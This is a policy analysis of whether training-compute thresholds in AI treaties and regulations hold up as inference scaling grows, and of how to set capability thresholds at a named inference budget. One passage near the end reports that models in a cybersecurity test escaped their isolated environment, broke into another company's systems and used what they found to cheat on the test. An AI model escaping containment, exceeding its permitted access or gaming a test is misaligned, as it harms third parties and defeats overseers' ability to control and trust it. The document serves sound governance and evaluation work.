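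With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with only about 4 billion weights, became competitive with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Its weights didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from inference. Venkatraman and colleagues also raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It beat Google's original Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost, which supports Noam Brown's claim that outsiders can build strong high-compute systems from released models.

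The other example in Goemans and colleagues is weaker. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. By Ord's rule, that increase is equivalent to using only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much training compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, also shows that the model that matched Gemini 3 Pro was a separately trained variant called Speciale. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers, so the comparison reflects different weights as well as extra tokens.

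In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord examined how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from training and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored using as few tokens as the earlier model, and attributed any improvement beyond that score to inference. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, inference accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the gain.

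The estimate covers only one pair of models. It doesn't mean that the earlier model could have made the same gains just by writing more, because reinforcement learning had taught Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference. A cap on post-training could therefore limit how much users later gain from inference. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute to post-train V3.2 as to pretrain it. A developer that did the same after a 10²⁴ FLOP pretraining run would exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in MIRI's draft.

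### Counting inference towards the threshold

The obvious fix is to count inference compute toward the cap as well. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose estimating how much inference per request is normal for a model of a given size, then converting any excess into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that increasing inference by two to three orders of magnitude usually reduces the training compute needed by about two, and that in mathematics and programming, an increase of five to six reduces it by three to four.

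In their example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Normal inference for a model that size uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but the developer uses 10¹⁵. They call this three extra orders of magnitude, but it is four. They count the extra inference as two orders of magnitude more training compute, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

Ord objects that a threshold that counts inference no longer classifies models. The current approach "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a regulator can apply it once, using the records of a training run. If inference counts, the same weights are below the threshold when one customer asks for a short answer and above it when another runs them for a week. The developer can't determine before release which side of the threshold a model will fall on, and once it has published the weights it may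 never know how people use them. The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varies by task, so the same amount of inference could put a model over the threshold for programming but not for other work.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge part of this difficulty. If developers can save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, regulators would have to monitor the use of models trained with far less compute, and hundreds of models already exceeded 10²³ FLOP when the two wrote. They suggest that developers may find heavy inference too expensive to use as a loophole. That is plausible for a service with millions of users, but not for someone who needs only a few answers.

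A regulator could avoid monitoring by assuming the same amount of extra inference for every model, but that amounts to lowering the training threshold. If the regulator assumes that users can increase inference 10,000-fold, and wants no model to exceed the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP, Ord's rule gives a training limit of about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests using two thresholds. The rules would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a smaller figure, such as 10²⁴, if post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This keeps the focus on the model, although Ord admits that it adds complexity and makes the threshold less clear-cut.

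It would cover DeepSeek-R1, which is above 10²⁴ FLOP and trained to reason at length. The Qwen example is harder to cover because its developers released the model to follow instructions, not as a dedicated reasoning model, and Venkatraman and colleagues improved it without retraining. They also found that a model can perform worse with their method after standard reinforcement learning than before it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had obtained large gains from repeated attempts before reasoning models existed. A regulator therefore can't reliably tell from a model's post-training how much it will gain from extra inference.

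The condition may not exclude many models either, because developers now train most leading models to reason. The rule would then come close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be clear but cover many more developers.

The figure of 10²⁴ is also too high by Ord's own rule. The two orders of magnitude between his thresholds correspond to about 720 times more inference, but his example uses 10,000 times more. A reasoning model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would fall below both thresholds, yet with that much inference it would perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

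## The case that training caps still limit what inference can add

MIRI's draft is the kind of agreement that Ord's argument threatens most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, provides the full text with commentary. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla used public benchmark results to examine whether the draft's thresholds could withstand inference scaling. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, mentored the project.

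### What the draft agreement allows

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The draft sets three limits on training.

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²² FLOP | Developer reports the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
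| Over 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP of any training | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current training methods. That is slightly less compute than developers used for some of the stronger models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. MIRI's cap is the lowest of the four. The other three prohibit training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and none has a fixed ban on post-training.

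Some evidence suggests that a cap on pretraining alone would become less effective as developers' compute budgets grew. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that divided a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in small models, with 20 million to 680 million weights. Extra reinforcement learning did not make up for weaker pretraining when budgets were small, but at larger budgets the best results came from giving reinforcement learning a larger share.

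The draft's post-training limit is mainly meant for older models, because any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Anyone could still run these models, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those whose weights are already public. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* puts the number above 10²⁵ at about 30.

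To enforce the limits, the coalition would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the cap with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

### What the draft says about inference

The draft doesn't limit how much inference people may run, although using a model for prohibited AI research would break its rules. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference. After that, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. But they saw reasoning models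 as an early sign that large amounts of training compute might become less necessary, and warned that the agreement might no longer be enough if governments delayed it.

Their verification method also favors inference. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could slow those connections so that the chips could still run models but not train large ones. A country that complied fully could still have an enormous amount of hardware for inference.

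The draft also restricts research, but it is unclear how far the restrictions cover better ways of using inference. The commentary says the ban has to include advances in inference algorithms. But the treaty text mentions methods for training general-purpose systems, and its definition of methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Someone who found a better way to combine a thousand attempts by an old model could argue that the ban did not apply.

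A technical body would test new models and use the results to revise the thresholds. Its director could lower a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The commentary also calls for this body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But the article on testing covers only models trained or post-trained under the agreement, so it gives the body no clear power to test older ones. A lower threshold would not affect those models either, because their training is already finished.

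### Ruiloba Portilla's comparison

Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with estimates of training compute from the research institute Epoch AI. The main comparison uses four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; the 2025 edition of an American mathematics exam; Humanity's Last Exam; and a test of reasoning about long documents.

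For each benchmark, the analysis sorts the runs by how many tokens the model wrote into eight bands of equal width on a log scale. It then averages the ten highest scores in each band. A second version does this separately for groups of models with similar training compute, each spanning half an order of magnitude.

In every half-year period of model releases, average scores rise with the number of tokens and then level off or fall. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that, as long as these patterns continue, the amount of training limits how much inference can add.

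The evidence for that limit is weak because the bands contain different models. McFadyen and colleagues' capability curves each follow one model as its budget grows, but here the highest band contains whichever models wrote the most, including some that use tokens inefficiently. The average can therefore level off even if every model in the band would improve with a larger budget. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%.

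Returns can diminish without reaching a plateau. In the earlier serial-scaling example, the gain per token shrinks with every doubling, but the score keeps rising. Ord's formula already includes diminishing returns, since each further order of magnitude of inference costs ten times as much as the last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a simple theory in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under this theory too, increasing inference brings diminishing returns, but it always remains a substitute for training. Refuting Ord would require showing that the gains stop, or nearly stop, within the range users can afford.

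### Both sides use nearly the same exchange rate

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied the trade-off between training and inference compute for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They looked at five techniques, including making repeated attempts and having a model write out its intermediate steps. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increased by somewhat more than one. Ruiloba Portilla summarizes their estimate as one to two orders of magnitude of inference for about one of training.

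They also found that the trade-off has limits. On a graph of training compute against inference compute, a curve through every combination that gives the same performance looks roughly like an L. Near the corner, a developer can replace some training with inference or the reverse, but along the arms, even a large increase in one hardly reduces the need for the other. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, the range over which the trade-off is useful is often a few orders of magnitude.

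Ruiloba Portilla found rough L-shapes in the newer data. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ to reach the same score. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training by one order of magnitude requires increasing inference by about 1.4 orders.

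The ratio of the token counts is 14.4, and log₁₀(14.4) is 1.16, so replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.16 orders of magnitude more inference, not the published 1.4. This makes inference a slightly better substitute, since one order of inference replaces 1 ÷ 1.16 = 0.86 orders of training, compared with 1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71 at the published rate. Both figures are imprecise because each group of models covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from groups nominally one order apart could differ by anything from half an order to one and a half. Developers of most closed models also don't disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates for them have wide margins of error.

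Counting tokens also overstates how much inference compute the smaller models use. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer weights, so each token takes less computation. If the smaller models in this comparison used a third as many weights per token, 14.4 times the tokens would take only 4.8 times the compute, or 0.68 orders of magnitude more. The analysis describes tokens as an imprecise measure of compute but doesn't correct for this.

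Even so, the published rate of 0.71 is almost identical to Ord's 0.7. This is partly due to a shared source, since Ord's essay for Forethought took its range from Villalobos and Atkinson and one earlier study. But the benchmark data are new, and both 0.71 and 0.86 fall within that range. The two sides therefore roughly agree on what an order of magnitude of inference is worth, but disagree about how many orders of magnitude a user can add before the gains stop.

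If the gains in Ord's example stopped after two orders of magnitude of extra inference instead of four, the 10²⁴ FLOP model would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not 6 × 10²⁶. This plateau would remove most of the threat that Ord describes, but the model's equivalent training compute would still be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How far inference can take a smaller model

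The best evidence for a limit on what inference can add comes from comparing two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nine times as much as gpt-oss-20b at 5.49 × 10²³. Ruiloba Portilla compared both at low and high reasoning effort, which shows how each model's performance changes when it writes more.

The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every budget tested. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to help a simulated customer, but the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. If this pattern is general, extra inference would help a model below the cap least on the difficult tasks that most worry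 regulators.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea that training limits what inference can add. It analyzes a simplified system that draws several candidate answers and uses a scoring function to choose among them. In that system, extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training if the scoring function is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The comparison between the gpt-oss models covers only two models at two effort settings, so it can't show where either would stop improving.

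The budgets in the wider dataset are small as well. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question. AISI's cyber tests use tens of millions of tokens per attempt, and some models were still improving when they reached the limit. The dataset's benchmarks mostly cover science and mathematics and have answers that are easy to check, so the results may not apply to long tasks such as cyberattacks.

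Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that repeated attempts are also left out. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis generally scores a model on its first attempt and averages the results if it runs the test more than once. But a user with a good verifier needs only one of many attempts to succeed. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that when answers were easy to check and failures did no harm, users could add six orders of magnitude of inference compute and save three orders of magnitude of training compute. That is a worse rate than 1.4 to 1, but it holds over a much larger range. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also notes that estimates based on longer reasoning mostly leave out the gains from choosing the best of many attempts.

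Developers could adapt to a cap on total training FLOP by increasing the gains from inference while staying under it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects users to make many attempts should train a smaller model on more text than in the standard recipe. Each attempt is then cheaper, so users can make more of them for the same money.

The number of tokens at which scores level off may also change over time. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores peaked at higher token counts over time on most of the benchmarks, but found no consistent change in how quickly scores rise with tokens. The data were too sparse to show whether models with the same training compute were gaining more from inference than before.

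### Using inference to train new models

Ruiloba Portilla gives more weight to Ord's other argument, that developers could use inference to produce training material for better models. Developers increasingly build models that are cheap to run, which would make this easier. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that performs best for a fixed amount of training compute. Inference prices are also falling quickly. This makes it more affordable to produce long, high-quality solutions as training data, but it doesn't show that developers have repeatedly improved their models this way.

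Under MIRI's draft, a developer might run an old 10²⁵ FLOP model for months and train a new 10²⁴ FLOP model on its best answers. The definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts a model's weights, and it isn't clear that the inference used to produce those answers would count towards the cap. For runs above 10²² FLOP, but not smaller ones, inspectors would still see the training data and the developer could use only approved techniques. The draft's definition of training methods includes data generation, so the technical body could refuse to approve this way of generating data.

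### A safety margin for inference

If negotiators can agree on how much extra inference to expect, they can lower the training cap to allow for it. Suppose they are willing to accept what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do at an ordinary inference budget, but nothing more capable. If users can usefully increase inference by a factor of M, and each order of inference is worth r orders of training, then

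training cap = 10²⁵ ÷ Mʳ.

With M = 100 and r = 0.7, the denominator is about 25 and the cap is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares this exchange rate with the one that the GPQA token counts imply.

| Increase in inference | Training cap at r = 0.7 | At r = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 4 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 times | 8 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 10,000 times | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

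Correcting the exchange rate halves the cap for a 100-fold increase in inference, but a wrong guess about where gains stop matters far more. If they continue to 10,000-fold, as in Ord's example, the cap has to be 25 times lower than if they stop at 100-fold. The cap would then be close to 10²² FLOP, and the coalition would have to prohibit nearly every run that MIRI's draft would allow with approval. If 10²⁵ FLOP is the highest acceptable level, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ leaves room for only about a 27-fold increase at r = 0.7.

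A cap of 4 × 10²³ would prevent developers from training new models between that figure and 10²⁵, a range that includes both gpt-oss models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train replacements with as much compute. The additional loss compared with MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would be smaller, because only gpt-oss-20b lies between the two caps.

Most of the burden would fall on people who never use unusual amounts of inference. They would get weaker models because someone else might use 100 times as much inference on a dangerous task. To match a 10²⁵ FLOP model, they would need 100 times as much inference for every answer, and the gpt-oss results suggest that even this might not be enough for hard problems.

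The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would cancel out the 25-fold margin in about three years. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a successful ban would also keep users from recovering the lost performance through better methods.

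A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s would reach 4 × 10²³ FLOP in under ten months, instead of the two years they need for 10²⁴. The coalition might have to monitor smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect chips to be difficult to find in clusters of fewer than about 100.

Lowering the cap would also not affect the roughly 30 models that already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. By the same formula, a user who gave one of them 100 times its normal inference compute could get the capability of a model trained with at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

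## The case for stating capability thresholds at a named budget

Governments could specify exactly how testers measure each model, as Noam Brown's proposals suggest, instead of lowering a training cap for everyone. A capability threshold would then consist of a success rate and the inference budget at which it applies. For example, a model would need safeguards if it could complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks with $1,000 of inference on each.

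The argument starts from the gap between what testers spend and what an attacker could spend. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) puts the usual budget for a dangerous-capability test at under $100 and notes that a government could easily spend $10 million. In a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he added that when companies wrote many of their safety policies, $10 million of inference would have got little more out of a model than $10. He took no position on whether companies should release models that are dangerous only at high budgets.

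AISI already tests models at several budgets and publishes the results as curves, which lets it distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues add that anyone comparing models against a safety threshold should test them under the same conditions and over the same wide range of budgets. But a regulator who has the whole curve still has to choose the budget at which the threshold applies.

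### Choosing the reference budget

Testers could avoid choosing a budget by running every model until it stops improving. AISI is working on something close to this, a "minimum informative budget" at which extra compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Brown thinks running models to a plateau is now impractical, because well-organised models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks.

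*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably gained from longer reasoning only up to about the maximum length they had used per task in training, while some newer models keep gaining well beyond that point, at least in some domains. A developer's training records therefore no longer show where gains will level off.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. Auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs. Piochi argues that the EU could add these duties to its code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. The duties would have applied directly to high-compute modes like Deep Think.

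The weakness is that this limit applies to each call, not to the whole task. Caparelli Piochi points out that an AI agent may make hundreds of calls to finish one task. If the limit is 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens without exceeding it. The declaration would have to cover whole tasks, but a developer can't always tell which calls belong to the same task, especially if a customer spreads them over several accounts.

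The remaining option is to start from the attacker's resources and time, as in the standard Goemans and colleagues describe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise defines a dangerous capability by what the model would enable a particular actor to do. The reference budget would be small for a lone criminal and perhaps $10 million for a government. CSIS adds that the actor may be the model itself, in which case the relevant budget is whatever compute it can obtain.

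The attacker's means are the best basis for choosing the budget, because the threshold is meant to stop attackers. The largest budget the product allows is still a useful minimum, since a developer has little excuse for selling a budget it hasn't tested.

### Tasks and success rates

A clause might require safeguards if the upper estimate of a model's success rate is 20% or more on an agreed set of cyber tasks, with the permitted tools and a budget of $1,000 per task. Drafters would have to define each part of that clause.

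Models with the same average success rate can differ in important ways. A model that always solves 10 tasks out of 50 scores 20%, and so does a model that solves each of the 50 one time in five. An attacker can rely on the first model for only ten tasks, but can probably get the second to do all 50 by trying repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also measure reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five separate runs. A clause could limit both the average success rate and reach, and treat a few especially dangerous tasks separately.

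The success rate should also cover everything an attacker could do within the budget, because $1,000 could pay for one long run or ten runs at $100. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it added only about three points, and three of the six models did worse. Testers should try both approaches and use the better result.

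### Tokens, money, time or attempts

Each way of measuring a budget has a fault that someone could exploit.

| Unit | Advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Testers can count them exactly | A token takes more computing on a larger model |
| Money | It matches what limits an attacker | Prices change, and developers set them |
| Time | It suits attacks with a deadline | A user can run many copies at once |
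| Attempts | They suit tasks that people can retry | One attempt can be of any length |

Even a token budget needs a definition of which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. They had to convert other published limits, which were given in output tokens, steps or hours. A developer that counted only output tokens could report a much smaller budget for the same run.

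A budget stated in money should cover more than inference. METR recommends including all costs, such as those of the experiments a model runs while it works. List prices are also largely irrelevant to an attacker who has stolen an account or runs a model on their own chips.

Drafters who set a budget in attempts also have to specify what happens between attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which discusses attacks on models' safeguards, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and stating the stopping rule and how far one attempt depends on another. Retrying also works better in a test than against some real targets, since a company that notices a failed break-in may fix the flaw before the next one. Princeton CITP's *The "Bubble" of Risk* limits retrying to settings where failed attempts leave no permanent trace.

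A sensible compromise is to set the reference budget in money, convert it to tokens at the price on the day of the test, and add a time limit. At $2 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 500 million tokens. The clause should also specify whether the $1,000 is a limit for each task or an average across tasks. METR notes that these are different measures, because someone with an average budget can abandon hopeless tasks and spend more on promising ones. A criminal with a hundred possible targets would probably spend the budget this way.

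### Permitted scaffolds and tools

The same budget can produce different results depending on the software around the model. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The later submissions added 25 percentage points to the success rate when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and nine when it didn't. Cyber tests should therefore provide this feedback, as a real target would, but tests of advice on slow laboratory work mostly should not. METR recommends telling a model its budget and how testers will score its work.

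No clause can list every useful scaffold. METR (2024) warned that it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Apollo Research (2024), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found no principled way to measure how hard testers had tried. Drafters could instead require tests to use the developer's own best scaffold and the best public ones available on the test date, which an inspector could at least check.

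They must also decide whether testers may change the weights. The methods Princeton CITP describes include fine-tuning an agent on its own successful runs. Its researchers improved an agent's performance with the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 chip, for less than $36. A test should allow fine-tuning if attackers can download the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

Developers will still lack access to some tools. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a government that combines a model with classified information, such as undisclosed software flaws. They suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build tests that include such information, though the results may not apply to other governments.

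### Beyond the tested range

Testers will often have to stop below the reference budget, so the clause must say how to extend the curve. Brown suggests projecting it from the slope observed so far, but says there has been little research on how to do so. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is more promising for inference than for scaffolds, though developers can't yet rely on it for important safety decisions. Because projections may be inaccurate, the clause could limit reliance on them, for example by forbidding projection beyond ten times the largest tested budget and requiring testers to compare the upper end of the projection with the threshold.

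Comparing the upper end also improves the developer's incentives. Under a rule that uses a single score, a developer can pass more easily by testing less. If the clause widens the margin as the projection gets longer, a short test makes passing harder.

The margin has to cover several kinds of error. Testers can calculate the error from a limited number of runs, but they can only estimate how far the curve might bend upwards or how much a better scaffold might add. Stating these allowances separately would avoid the problem with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, where a single margin has to cover every kind of improvement between tests.

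### Events that force a retest

The EU code gives no figure for how much inference compute can increase before a model needs to be reassessed, and a named budget supplies one. If the developer starts selling a mode that lets customers use more than the reference budget on a task, the earlier test result no longer covers the product.

A fall in price has a similar effect when the reference budget is in money, because the same $1,000 buys more tokens. Brown thinks a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If the clause fixed the budget in tokens instead, falling prices would not change the threshold, but more people could afford to cross it.

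If the product limit rises or the price falls, the regulator may only need to look further along the existing curve. Testers need new runs when the new budget lies outside the range over which the clause allows them to project. A better scaffold, however, can move the whole curve. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch benchmark leaderboards, code repositories and social media for such techniques. The clause could then require new runs whenever a public scaffold raises the model's score by, say, five points at the same budget.

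### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 20% at $1,000 per task and the model costs $2 per million tokens, so the reference budget is 500 million tokens. Testers run the model ten times on each of 100 tasks and stop every run at 50 million tokens, or $100.

| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $10 | 6.0% |
| 25 million | $50 | 10.2% |
| 50 million | $100 | 12.0% |
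| 500 million | $1,000 | 18.0% (projected) |

The last doubling of the budget added 1.8 points, or 6 points per tenfold increase. Extending the curve in a straight line adds another 6 points and gives 18% at the reference budget.

The testers then calculate the upper limit of that projection. It equals the success rate at 5 million tokens plus twice the gain between 5 million and 50 million. Runs solved in the first stage (6% of the total) therefore count once, and runs solved in the second (another 6%) count twice. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% upper limit is

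18% + 1.645 × √[(0.06 × 1² + 0.06 × 2² − 0.18²) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 20.7%.

The standard multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit is 1.645. The calculation covers only chance variation between runs, so suppose the clause adds two percentage points to allow for a steeper curve or a better scaffold. The upper estimate is then 22.7%.

| Rule | Figure compared with 20% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single score at the tested budget | 12.0% | Release |
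| Central projection at $1,000 | 18.0% | Release |
| Upper estimate at $1,000 | 22.7% | Add safeguards or test further |

The developer might prefer to test further. Running 500 new attempts to the full budget would cost up to $500,000, compared with up to $100,000 for the original test. If 15% of the new attempts succeeded, the upper estimate would be 19.6% with the same two-point allowance, and the model would pass. If 18% succeeded, as the straight line predicts, the model would fail.

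Suppose the model passes and the price of tokens then falls. On the original straight line, the model reaches 20% at about 1.1 billion tokens. Those tokens cost about $2,150 at the test price of $2 per million, but $1,000 once the price falls to 93 cents. A regulator should therefore reassess well before the price has halved, even though nobody has changed the model.

### Would a high reference budget catch every model?

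If the reference budget is $10 million per task, most new models might exceed the threshold, and the clause would no longer help a regulator decide which ones need attention. Models with more training compute would still score higher, as Ruiloba Portilla found, but that difference is little help if they all exceed the threshold.

A better reply is to attach different duties to different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of the curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end what well-funded attackers could do. A model that reaches 20% for $100 is dangerous in the hands of almost any customer, so the developer might have to withhold it. One that reaches 20% only for $1 million might need strong protection against theft of its weights and checks on the few customers who spend that much.

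Regulators can also compare the model with people. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as people given the same money. Above that budget, an attacker would do better to hire experts, so the model adds less danger. The comparison is imperfect because many experts would refuse to help with a crime, and those who agreed might tell others. It also sets no upper limit on the budget if AI agents outperform people at every level of spending.

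### Bargaining over the number

A company or country with a strong model will want a low reference budget. In the worked example, lowering it from $1,000 to $100 would turn a failure into a comfortable pass. Negotiators could present this as a technical adjustment, and few outsiders would notice.

This is a real weakness, but training caps have it too. The caps proposed for international agreements range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With a capability curve, negotiators can at least see which existing models would pass at each budget. They could also agree first on a description of the budget, such as what a criminal group could spend in three months, and have a technical body convert it into a number each year. The body might need to keep some curves confidential, since a published curve for a dangerous task would show attackers how much they need to spend.

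### Can testers afford it?

Outside testers are already short of time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, and that many share a single connection to it and quickly reach their usage limits. Harder tests also require spending on more than tokens. A contractor asked to build a more difficult cyber benchmark said it would have to buy undisclosed software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

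AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes one way to make testing cheaper. Some advanced tests now require hundreds of millions of tokens, so AISI has released a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. The clause could also require developers to pay for the tests and to give testers enough access, since developers own or rent most of the necessary computers.

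That would probably be enough for a reference budget of $1,000, but not for one of $10 million. If testers could project only one order of magnitude, each run would cost up to $1 million, and 1,000 runs would cost up to $1 billion. Testers would have to either use far fewer tasks and runs, which would widen the margin for error, or project much further. The clause depends heavily on forecasting when the reference budget is very high.

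Extra money also can't make up for a lack of time. Brown notes that the only sure way to know what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. Some evaluators quoted by Axios want outside testing to start during training, which would give them more time. But early results might not apply to the finished model, so testers would still have to recheck a sample of them before release.

Long tests of capable models can be dangerous too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information from those systems that helped them cheat on the test. A clause that requires longer runs should therefore also require secure test environments, and testers should check that each success is genuine before counting it.

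### Models with published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights has no product limit to declare, because anyone with enough chips can run the model for as long as they like. Caparelli Piochi would require these developers to disclose information in the model card instead. The disclosure could warn others about what the model can do at high budgets, but it wouldn't limit anyone's use.

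A reference budget based on an attacker's means still works for these models, because it doesn't depend on what the developer sells. Retesting is the harder problem. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* observes that better scaffolds and post-training could make a published model much more dangerous over time. No developer's test team can reproduce the work of everyone in the field who might improve it. Redwood suggests forecasting these improvements and monitoring them by repeatedly testing the model with current methods.

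Monitoring works well for a model on the developer's own computers, because the developer can lower the limit, add safeguards or withdraw the model if a retest shows that it has crossed the threshold. If the weights have been published, the same result is still useful for warning potential victims, but nobody can recall the copies.

The clause would therefore have to be stricter for models whose weights will be published. A single decision before release would need to allow for fine-tuning, future scaffolds and several years of lower prices. If testers expected prices to fall tenfold while people were still using the model, a $1,000 reference budget would have to cover what $10,000 buys today. In the worked example, that is 5 billion tokens. The straight line gives 24% at that point, so even the central projection would be over the threshold.

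## The case for limiting compute at the time of use

A reference budget is a guess about how much compute an attacker will use. If governments limited inference compute, a test at the highest permitted budget would cover all lawful use. Few draft agreements propose such a limit. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate models by their training compute. They also note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count inference.

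An agreement could cap a computing facility's speed, or it could require companies that sell access to models to limit and monitor their customers. A speed cap would do little to restrict inference budgets of the size that changes test results. Limits on customers could affect those budgets, but they would not bind a state that runs models on its own chips.

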